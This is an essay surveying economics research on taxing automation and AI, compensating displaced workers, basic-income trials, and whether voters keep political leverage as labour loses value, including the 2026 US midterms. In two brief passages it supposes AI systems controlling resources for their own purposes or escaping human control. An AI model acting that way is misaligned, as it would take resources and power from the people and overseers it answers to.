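Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that companies automate too fast even in terms of efficiency. Suppose a clerk who earns $50,000 a year loses the job, lives on $25,000 a year for two years while retraining and looking for work, and then earns $45,000 a year. The clerk would like to borrow against that later income, but banks rarely lend to the unemployed. The company that automates the job discounts its future profits at the market interest rate and has no reason to consider that the clerk's losses come in the years when the clerk most needs money.

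In their simulation, fitted to American data, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years and is close to zero by year 25. The tax slows automation, which takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The welfare of workers in automated jobs rises by the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is a modest 0.20%, but the tax closes more than half of the welfare gap between workers in automated jobs and other workers. To help those in automated jobs as much with wage supplements, the government would have to give each of them about $20,000 on average, or $200 billion for ten million workers.

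*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) supports a similar tax for a different reason. In its model, the government can observe what people earn but not what they could earn, so it has to offer everyone the same tax schedule. If that schedule is very generous to people with a routine worker's income, a highly paid professional can qualify by working only a few hours a week. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine and professional work, so professionals have less reason to cut their hours and the government can give routine workers more.

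The tax is worth having only while the workforce includes people who chose routine jobs before the machines arrived and can't switch now. Younger people can still choose, and a robot tax would weaken their reason to learn something else. In the December 2020 revision, the best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third, and zero once the older workers have retired. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists explain that earlier technologies often spread so slowly that workers kept their jobs and only their children had to adapt. Faster automation also affects people mid-career.

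By that timeline, the decade with the highest tax is nearly over. A new wave of AI that threatens different occupations would restart the timeline, but Beraja and Zorzi's tax also has most of its effect in the first decade. With a seven-year policy lag, most of that decade would pass before the government collected anything. A temporary tax may also be hard to end. Rebelo and colleagues note that at every later date the government would be tempted to abandon its plan and tax robots again, because by then another generation would have chosen its occupations.

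Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, argue that the right tax on robots depends mainly on how much one more robot changes wages at each level of the income distribution. Economists can measure this without modelling how robots and people share tasks. One study they use found that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, an extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Governments can already redistribute through the income tax, so a robot tax is needed only for the redistribution that the income tax does badly. In their April 2022 draft, the right robot tax is 3.78% to 6.42%. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives the final range as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

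Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax on robots may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. Once an economy has many robots, adding another may hardly change relative wages, but taxing it still reduces output.

Their estimates come from industrial robots, which mostly replaced factory workers on modest pay. If AI lowers the wages of lawyers and programmers more than those of nurses and plumbers, it narrows the pay gap between the two groups, and the same reasoning could justify a subsidy instead of a tax. If AI affects wages much more than industrial robots did, the best tax could instead be higher. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about AI, although they are good evidence about past automation.

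### Compensation out of other people's gains

A government could instead let automation proceed and compensate those who lose from it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how AI affects the wages of three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, so its wage has to match the price of the AI that competes with it. The second group is needed both to build AI and to work alongside it, so its wage rises faster than output. The third group, which includes doctors and teachers, does neither, and its wage grows in line with output.

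The tax on the gainers depends on what the government promises the losers. The table applies Jackson and Kanik's formulas to a simple case with two equal-sized groups, where each person starts on $50 and only the second group can build AI. Productivity is set to 1 at the point when companies first find AI worth using.

| AI productivity | Replaceable workers' wage | AI builders' wage | Tax on builders to restore the others' $50 | Tax on builders to split income equally |
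|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $25 | $100 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | $17 | $150 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | $12.50 | $200 | 19% | 47% |

If the promise is only that nobody ends up with less than before, the tax rises to a peak of 25% and then falls, because the builders' wages grow faster than the shortfall. If the promise is an equal share of the gains, the tax has to keep rising. The first promise is hardest to keep early on, because between the first two rows the replaceable workers' pay halves while total income grows by only a quarter.

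In this model, retraining doesn't narrow the wage gap between AI builders and the workers AI can replace. If many of those workers become builders, the builders' wage falls at first. That makes AI cheaper to produce, which lowers the wage of everyone who still competes with it, until the ratio between the two wages is back where it was. Retraining still helps the workers who become builders, and it leaves fewer people on the low wage.

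The taxes in the table do no damage because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours however much they take home. Workers also receive all the income in this version of the model, so it can't show what happens when the labour share falls. Jackson and Kanik suggest interpreting the tax broadly, as a tax on anything that gains from the production of AI, including specialised hardware, energy and land.

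### What the government can tax as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out a ceiling on what any tax on wages can raise. If the rate goes too high, people work less and revenue falls. With a capital share of s, and ε measuring how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay, the most a wage tax can raise is

(1 − s) / (1 + ε(1 − s)) of GDP.

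A tax on capital income at rate t raises t × s of GDP, ignoring any effect on investment. The next table compares the two, with ε set to 0.5 for illustration and all revenue given as a percentage of GDP.

| Capital share | 25% tax on capital income | 25% tax on wages | Most that any wage tax can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 15% | 46% |
| 60% | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 18% |
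| 95% | 23.75% | 1.25% | 5% |

A country that taxed wages and capital income at 25% would collect 25% of GDP whatever capital's share of income. Most countries tax capital more lightly. With rates of 25% on wages and 10% on capital income, revenue falls from 19% of GDP to 13% as the capital share rises from 40% to 80%.

Korinek and Lockwood would nevertheless tax consumption before capital. A constant tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. If shops add 25% to every price, a dollar buys a fifth less, whether its owner earned it last week or inherited it. Delaying a purchase doesn't avoid the tax, so the tax gives people no reason to save less. A tax on the ordinary return to capital does discourage saving, and therefore the building of machines. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with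 a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people, so a consumption tax can fall more heavily on them. Paying out the revenue equally reverses this. Under a 25% tax, someone who spends $20,000 before tax pays $5,000 and someone who spends $200,000 pays $50,000. If they are the only two people in the country, each receives $27,500. But the tax doesn't reach income that owners keep reinvesting for decades, so in Growiec and colleagues' comparison it does less about inequality than a tax on capital. The two papers give different advice largely because only Korinek and Lockwood count the cost of lost investment.

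### Why the money is scarcest early

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about 10% of GDP. If capital receives 40% of GDP and replacing worn-out equipment takes 15%, as in the earlier example, owners have 25% left. A 25% tax on that would raise a little over 6% of GDP. It would raise the full 10% only if the money spent on replacement were taxed too. The tax would also have to come on top of the taxes owners already pay.

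In the case where the labour share falls to 45% and growth stays at 2%, compensating workers would take 15% of GDP. Owners would receive 55% of GDP, or 40% after replacing equipment, so the government would need an extra 37.5% tax on their net income to fund the compensation. If the economy later became four times as large, the same sum would be less than 4% of GDP. The government would therefore need the highest tax rate while growth was still ordinary, as owners could point out.

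Taxing the profits of AI companies wouldn't at first raise enough to compensate the workers who lose from AI. Jackson and Kanik also model a single company that controls AI. When AI first becomes worth using, the company sells little of it at a small margin, so its profit is tiny. But competition from AI lowers the wage of every replaceable worker, including those who still have their jobs. In the simulation, the company's entire profit doesn't cover those losses until AI is almost six times as productive as when companies first used it. Until then, the government also has to tax the workers who gain to compensate the others in full.

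A public stake in companies also takes time to build. If every company had to give a public fund new shares worth 1% of its total each year, the fund would own about 7% of the companies after seven years and 18% after twenty. If owners' net income is 25% of GDP and the fund somehow covered all capital, including housing, it could pay each American adult about $2,000 a year after seven years and $5,400 after twenty, at today's GDP. Cheng and Schaal cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want governments to start experimenting now because spreading ownership widely would take decades.

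Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes earlier tax innovations, such as the modern income tax and value added tax, as responses, sometimes belated, to major shifts in the economy.

### Full automation: owning the machines or taxing them

Once machines can do everything, a robot tax no longer protects jobs, and a country that relies on capital taxes has to choose between taxing capital owners and giving everyone a share of the capital. In theory, households would get the same income from a 30% tax on profits, paid out equally, as from a public fund that owned 30% of all capital and paid out its profits.

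Growiec and colleagues prefer ownership because it is harder to undo. A stake in capital grows automatically with the economy, whereas a cash benefit has to be raised repeatedly, and owners have an incentive to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits. Korinek and Lockwood add that ownership works as insurance, because the stake pays a lot if AI replaces workers and little if AI falls short of expectations, in which case people still have their wages. This works only if people can't sell their stakes. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash.

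A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public, avoids that problem because individuals have no shares to sell. But seizing the shares would deter the investors who pay for new machines. To buy them at the market price, the state would first need the money, and the price would already include the profits that investors expect from AI.

Consumption taxes could fail at this stage. The owners of AI might already have everything they want to buy and reinvest almost all their income, or AI systems might control resources and use them for their own purposes. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, taxing the AI's capital more heavily lets people consume more now but slows the capital's growth. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With other plausible preferences and very productive AI, it is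 about 11%. They assume that the government can still make the AI pay, but their model doesn't address whether it would have the power to do so.

### Investment, tax bases and borders

A tax on rents avoids much of the usual objection to all these taxes, that they would discourage the investment that makes everyone richer. Rents are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. Suppose a company needs a return of 8% to build a $100 million data centre. Under a 25% cash-flow tax, it deducts the whole cost at once, which saves it $25 million in tax, and later pays a quarter of what the data centre earns. If the project returns $108 million, the company has put in $75 million and keeps $81 million, still a return of 8%. If it returns $130 million, the government gets $32.5 million for the $25 million it gave up.

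This reply is good in theory, but it makes the early shortage of money worse. During a construction boom, companies deduct more than they earn, so the government collects very little, or pays out, until the boom is over. It is also hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. An investor who loses everything on nine of ten start-ups needs an enormous return on the tenth, and that return can look like a rent.

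Defining what to tax is another difficulty. A washing machine and a spreadsheet both replace human work, but few people would call either a robot. Companies decide how much text counts as one token, so they could reduce a tax on tokens by fitting more text into each. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but 1,000% to a price of 10 cents, and customers might then run free models on their own computers. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI services when households buy them, through existing sales or value added taxes, and exempting businesses so that the tax doesn't slow production. Electricity is easy to meter, as Growiec and colleagues point out, and land can't be moved abroad, but natural resources earn only a small share of income.

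Because companies can move machines and profits abroad, one proposal would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. A company that made 30% of its sales in France would owe France the same amount wherever it kept its headquarters. Under another proposal, from the AI Futures Project, governments would agree on a cap for chips and robots, auction permits to build them and share the revenue. Owners would pay before they had anything to hide or move, but the scheme would need close monitoring and would work only if the main AI powers joined.

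Countries that own little AI have a harder problem. If capital receives 80% of a country's GDP but foreigners own half of that capital, a 25% tax on residents' capital income raises 10% of GDP, instead of the 20% it would raise if residents owned all of it. The government can also tax foreign-owned data centres on its soil, as long as they stay there. If the machines are abroad and the country imports their services, the profits aren't part of its GDP. The government can tax sales of those services, but residents would probably pay most of that tax.

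Growiec and colleagues show that measured inequality within such a country can even fall, because the income that would have made some residents very rich goes abroad, which leaves the country poorer. In their equations, it makes no difference to residents whether the income goes to foreign shareholders or to AI systems that have escaped human control. A government with savings could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does. Poorer countries would need help from the countries that own the machines, and national redistribution does not provide it.

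### What people do with the cash

A government that can fund a regular income for people also needs to know how they will respond to it. The non-profit OpenResearch ran the largest American trial of such payments. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and from late 2020 it paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

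In the first version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported that people who received the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce than the control group and worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, a drop of roughly 12 cents for each dollar they received. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The extra time went mainly to leisure. The payments didn't lead to better jobs, and there was no clear increase in education except possibly among the youngest recipients.

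Other trials have found even less effect on work. In *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (2025), Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues evaluated a German trial that paid €1,200 a month for three years to just over a hundred people who lived alone. Recipients kept working about as much as the control group. The results don't really conflict, because the German sample is much smaller and the two countries have different benefits and labour markets.

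Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue, and residents expect the payments to continue. In recent decades the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose combined employment had tracked Alaska's before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment didn't fall is that residents spent the money locally, so shops and restaurants hired more staff, which offset any choice by others to work less.

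A trial with 1,000 recipients spread over two states can't detect that kind of effect, because they are too few to change local wages, prices or rents. The recipients also didn't pay for the programme, and they might have cut their hours further if a tax on their wages had funded it. Payments that end after three years give people a reason to keep their jobs, while a lifelong income might lead some to leave work for good. Alaska's dividend partly avoids these problems, but it is about a tenth of what OpenResearch paid, and it comes from oil.

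The trials also took place in economies with plenty of jobs, so they measured how many people stop working when they could continue. That matters a lot early in automation, when taxes on wages still fund most government spending. If the jobs have already been automated, having fewer people look for work reduces output only slightly and may raise wages for the rest. It then matters more whether landlords raise rents when every tenant has an extra $1,000 a month, and what happens to a town where most adults live on the payment. No experiment has tested either across a whole economy.

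## Political power: whether voters can still win redistribution when labour is worth less

A country could choose the right tax and test the payments but never make them, because the people who would fund them might by then be able to refuse. That is the case for acting early, even if most of the money arrives late. If the owners of AI promise today to share the gains of explosive growth in 2060, workers may no longer be able to enforce that promise when the time comes.

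### Why elites gave workers the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution led the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Europe to give the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. When a revolt threatened, the elite could pay for peace, but everyone knew that the payments would stop once the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could keep the payments going themselves.

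Invented numbers can show how their model works. Four fifths of the population earn $50 a day and the rest earn $300, so the average is $100. People hide their income if the tax rate goes above 30%, so no government taxes more than that. A 30% tax, paid out equally, gives everyone $30. A poor person pays $15 in tax and so ends up with $65. A revolution would destroy 52% of the economy and leave the rest to be shared among the poor alone, which comes to $60 each. But revolt is possible only in some years, when the poor are organised or the state is weak.

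| What the elite offers | Poor person's average daily income | Enough to prevent a revolution worth $60? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | No |
| Transfers when revolt threatens, one year in four | $53.75 | No |
| Transfers when revolt threatens, three years in four | $61.25 | Yes |
| The vote, and so transfers every year | $65 | Yes |

(The averages treat money now and money later as equally valuable.)

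An elite that rarely faces the threat of revolt has to extend the vote, while one under constant threat can offer payments instead. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, built a welfare state first.

Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found strong support for it. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which a government's own reforms are unlikely to have caused. The link from votes to redistribution is weaker. British inequality fell steeply after the reforms, from a Gini coefficient of 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, but the first state pension came only in 1909. Most of that fall must have come from changes in what people earned, and Acemoglu and Robinson give part of the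 credit to a growing number of skilled workers. With AI, changes in earnings might not reduce inequality in this way again.

AI could make a revolt more or less valuable to the poor. Machines are easier to seize than skills, so a revolution might capture more of an automated economy. But automated police and weapons could make a revolt impossible to win or too destructive to be worthwhile. If a revolution in the example destroyed 60% of the economy instead of 52%, it would be worth only $50 to the poor, and the elite could stop offering anything.

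People who already have the vote are in a stronger position. In the model, nobody can take it away, so the poor would keep their $65 however little employers needed them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. It might become easier if those people could no longer strike and the army no longer needed them as soldiers.

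### Three arguments that people will lose their leverage

Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, worry about a loop between inequality and democracy:

1. AI reduces the demand for many people's work, which raises inequality.
2. Higher inequality gives the rich more influence over government and makes everyone else more discontented.
3. Both of these weaken democracy.
4. Weaker democracies adopt policies that raise inequality further, and the loop starts again.

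There is decent evidence for the third premise. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found in 2025 that elected leaders are more likely to erode democracy in unequal countries. The influence of the rich is harder to measure. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect once they controlled for the views of the rich and of interest groups. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those.

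The fourth premise looks weakest, because it requires a strong feedback loop between inequality and politics. If every rise in inequality led through politics to another half as large, an initial rise of one point would eventually become a total rise of two points. Inequality would grow without limit only if each further rise were at least as large as the one before, much as growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model only when Φ is above 1. Nobody has measured how strong the political loop is.

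*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a darker conclusion and doesn't need inequality to get there:

1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they can't function without them.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role.
3. Competition pushes institutions to use the substitute, even if nobody wants the overall result.
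4. Institutions then have less reason to respond to people, who gradually lose the means to correct them.

Everything here depends on the word "partly". States need people for several things, and AI would replace them at different times.

| What people supply | What would weaken their hold | When |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and the threat to stop working | AI that can do the job, or an employer who can plausibly threaten to use it | Early, one occupation at a time |
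| Taxes on wages | A falling labour share | Gradually |
| Soldiers and police | Reliable machines that can use force | Probably later |
| Votes | A government that ignores or abolishes elections | Whenever a government can get away with it |

The best evidence for the first premise is *Taxing the Rich* (2016), in which the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries. They found that mass conscription reliably led to heavy taxes on the rich, while democracy and high inequality did not. Voters thought that if ordinary men had to fight, the rich should have to pay, an argument they could not make if drones did the fighting.

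Peacetime evidence is less worrying. American union membership fell from 20% of employees in 1983 to 10% in 2019, so workers lost much of their power to strike. Over roughly the same period, public social spending rose from about 13% of GDP to 18%. Much of the increase paid for the pensions and health care of people who had stopped working.

The third premise is also open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. But people who are losing power might interrupt that progress by banning some uses of AI or refusing to let companies build what it needs.

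Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil:

1. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in revenue.
2. AI that replaces labour will bring in that revenue without them.
3. Governments that don't depend on their people for revenue, such as those of many oil states, do a poor job of raising their living standards.
4. Governments and companies that live on AI will therefore stop investing in people, unless someone changes their incentives.

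*The Intelligence Curse* treats this as avoidable. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that keeps people economically useful, and they want stronger democratic institutions. Their third premise is the easiest to test, since dozens of countries have relied on oil revenue.

### Oil states and their citizens

Michael Ross, a political scientist, brought the idea into mainstream statistical research with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). In data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, he found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people make fewer demands. They can afford larger security forces. And oil brings in money without the education and factory work that help people to organise.

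Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this compares countries that differ in many other ways. A poor autocracy with no other source of revenue may pump as much oil as it can, so that autocracy causes the dependence on oil. Haber and Menaldo followed countries from as far back as 1800 and compared each one with itself before and after its resource income grew. Becoming more dependent on oil or minerals didn't make countries more authoritarian, and in some tests they became more democratic.

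Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only from about the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies kept most of the profits. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil entrenches rulers when the money goes directly to the state.

Private companies earn most of the profits from AI today, so the earlier period may be the closer comparison. A government that relied on five AI companies for half its revenue would need their cooperation but not that of most voters, so it would have good reason to listen to the companies.

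Oil states also treat their citizens better than the argument implies. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, claims that most citizens of oil-rich Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long provided free health care and many public jobs. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens get most of these benefits even though the economy hardly needs their labour, while the foreigners who do nearly all the private-sector work get few of them.

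Saudi citizens receive money from the state but have little say over it. When revolts spread across the Arab world in 2011, the government announced about $130 billion of extra spending but did not offer an elected parliament. This is the third row of the table from Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The monarchy can withdraw such spending once it feels less threatened.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, and when companies found large oil reserves in 1969, the country already had competitive elections, an honest civil service and a working tax office. It now taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves the state's oil income in a public fund. Rich democracies facing AI look more like Norway in 1969 than Saudi Arabia, which is the best reason for optimism in the oil evidence. But Norway is a weak test of what happens when labour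 loses its value, because most Norwegians work and pay tax, and the fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending. The oil companies also couldn't move the oil to a country with lower taxes.

The experience of oil states also suggests a way to design a public stake in AI. If the returns go straight into the government's budget, the government needs its citizens less. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development has proposed that oil countries pay the money to citizens first and then tax some of it back. The government would have similar revenue, but it would have to ask voters for it. Citizens who receive the full amount are also more likely to notice when it shrinks.

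### How people voted when robots arrived

Industrial robots provide a milder test of how people vote when machines take their work. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labour markets across the United States. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had installed, and used European robot adoption to rule out purely American causes. More exposed areas swung further towards Donald Trump between 2012 and 2016. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure hadn't risen in the years before the election. The effect could still have been small, because Trump won each of those states by less than 0.8 percentage points, and 0.4% of voters changing sides would have been enough to reverse the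 result.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A welder displaced by a robot may now be a security guard, so data on current jobs would miss the loss. They instead predicted which job each person would probably have held before robots arrived, and measured exposure by combining how easily a robot could do that job with how fast the person's country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for hostility to immigration and other common explanations.

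Technology can change how people vote even when they keep their jobs. Thomas Kurer found that support for the populist right grew mainly among routine workers who were still employed but felt their status slipping. With Aina Gallego and Nikolas Schöll, he also found that British workers with middling or high levels of education gained from computers at work between 1997 and 2017, and became more likely to vote and to support the governing party.

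These votes have rarely brought redistribution to the people who cast them. Trump's first administration raised tariffs and cut the tax rate on company profits from 35% to 21%. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that his 2025 tax and spending law would cost a household in the poorest tenth about $1,200 a year and give one in the richest tenth about $13,600. Poland is an exception. After the nationalist Law and Justice party won in 2015, it introduced a large monthly child benefit, which its opponents kept when they returned to power.

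Voters may not connect automation with redistribution. In European surveys, workers in routine jobs favour more redistribution, but when Baobao Zhang told Americans in an experiment that machines threatened many jobs, their views on policy hardly changed. This is partly because people can't tell who will lose. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable, and suggests that this may be why public opinion about AI remains unsettled. Workers who expect other occupations to be replaced instead of their own are unlikely to form a strong coalition for redistribution.

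AI could have different political effects from industrial robots because it threatens different people's jobs. Lawyers, programmers and civil servants vote more often than factory workers, and they know how to lobby. Politicians may find them harder to ignore, but they could also lobby to protect their own professions rather than to help everyone else.

### The 2026 midterms

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that AI became a major issue in an American general election for the first time in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Local voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten Ohio towns and villages that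 voted on charter changes to restrict very large data centres approved them.

The AI industry's political spending had poor results in the closest contests. AI-funded super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and has taken $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is another main donor. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't allow its donation to be used on elections.

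The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side clearly got the result it wanted. In South Carolina, a Republican candidate for the Senate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" also lost, despite $4.8 million in support from groups linked to Leading the Future.

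The results are poor evidence that money can't buy AI policy, because money went to both sides and donors choose which races to fund. By another count, in Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, groups that want more regulation outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, could advertise a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A network can look powerful because it picked safe seats, or weak because it backed close races in a bad year for its party, whatever effect its advertisements have.

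The AI groups also spent little compared with what is at stake. One percentage point of American national income is more than $300 billion a year, nearly 4,000 times what they spent. Owners facing a tax of 10% of GDP would have reason to spend far more. They can also lobby after the election, when fewer voters are watching. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) warns that legislators of both parties have a long habit of giving in to the technology industry.

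Most people also didn't vote mainly about AI. The economy was the top issue for about four in ten voters and the state of democracy for about three in ten, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but most Republicans who didn't want one nearby still voted Republican. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because each was about a single issue. They show that voters can still stop something the industry badly wants, but not whether voters would win a share of its income, because the measures were about land, electricity and local control.

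Residents who can refuse a data centre have leverage that doesn't depend on their wages. AI companies need sites and electricity, and residents can withhold permission or charge for it, much as Norway charged for its oil. But residents have the most leverage before construction starts, and a company can often find another town.

National redistribution will take longer. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. But President Trump can veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Unless he signs it or two thirds of both houses override his veto, a new tax on AI's owners has to wait for a new president in January 2029, more than two years after the midterms, and the tax office then has to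 start collecting it.

### Voters who don't work

Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that governments look after people only while they work. Social Security pays about 5% of American GDP a year, mostly to people who have left the workforce, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut it. Retired people have no employer to strike against, but they vote in large numbers.

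Pensioners are an imperfect comparison for people who lose their jobs to AI. Pensioners can say that they paid in, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day, whereas the owners of AI wouldn't expect to become unemployed. Pensioners are also a minority supported by a large majority, while after full automation most people would depend on a few owners. That majority could win any election, but it could do much less if the owners refused to accept the result.

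In purely electoral terms, automation should strengthen the demand for redistribution. In the earlier example, a poor person with $50 in a country with an average income of $100 gains $15 from a 30% tax. Suppose AI halves that person's own income to $25 and raises the average to $150. The same tax now takes $7.50 and pays out $45, a gain of $37.50. But in practice, redistribution tends to be smallest where inequality is greatest, a pattern the economic historian Peter Lindert called the Robin Hood paradox.

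Rich democracies tend to survive. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects that growth and capable governments may offset some of the strain AI puts on advanced democracies. This is less reassuring if rich countries stayed democratic not because of wealth itself, but because they got rich through the work of educated people, whom rulers couldn't easily do without. The oil monarchies got rich another way and have not become democracies.

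A visible shock could help voters win redistribution. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, compares the coming presidential election with that of 1932, which brought Franklin Roosevelt to power, and calls for a new social contract. OpenAI has an interest in what that contract contains. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo provide better evidence. They found that Americans who lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 favoured more redistribution for years afterwards. The payroll data suggest that AI is hurting workers of about that age first. If these workers also come to favour redistribution and their views last, voters with those views will make up a growing part of the electorate in the 2030s and 2040s, when many of the models project the larger losses.

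Voters would find it easier to defend a payment that already existed. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell traced how older Americans became a powerful political group. In the early 1950s they took part in politics less than younger adults did. As Social Security grew, it gave them an income, free time in retirement, and something to lose. The poorest pensioners, who depended on it most, became especially active in protecting it. A small dividend from AI, started while workers can still insist on one, might gain defenders in the same way.

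## The legislative record of 2025 and 2026

Congress has already started one small payment of this kind, but it goes to babies and wasn't created because of AI. As of early December 2026, American legislators' other proposals for sharing AI's gains were still bills or plans.

The proposals have quickly become much bolder. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training. Between June and September 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to take half the stock of large AI companies, to tax their tokens and to tax their excess profits. They did so before the harm was clear; as of July, there was no evidence that AI had widely disrupted the labour market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private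 AI Firms* (2026). With Chinese imports, economists recognised the damage only after the shock had peaked.

Recognizing the problem early saves time only if a law follows. Any bill that hasn't passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Investment accounts for children

President Trump signed the enacted measure, which created Trump Accounts, on 4 July 2025 as part of a large tax law. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, according to the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts*. The accounts opened on 4 July 2026. Cal State LA's *$1.5 Billion Deposited in Child Retirement Accounts* (2026) reports that 7 million children had one by late July 2026, and that 1.7 million of them qualified for the $1,000. The government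 therefore owed those children $1.7 billion, so the $1.5 billion deposited would fall short even if none of it came from families. This is consistent with Fortune's (2026) report that some parents were still waiting for the money.

A year from law to payment is fairly quick, but the sums are tiny. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so four years of $1,000 deposits will come to at most $15 billion, or less than 0.01% of household wealth. Children can't withdraw anything until the year they turn 18, which is 2043 for the oldest. If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, each deposit will have grown to about $2,400 by then.

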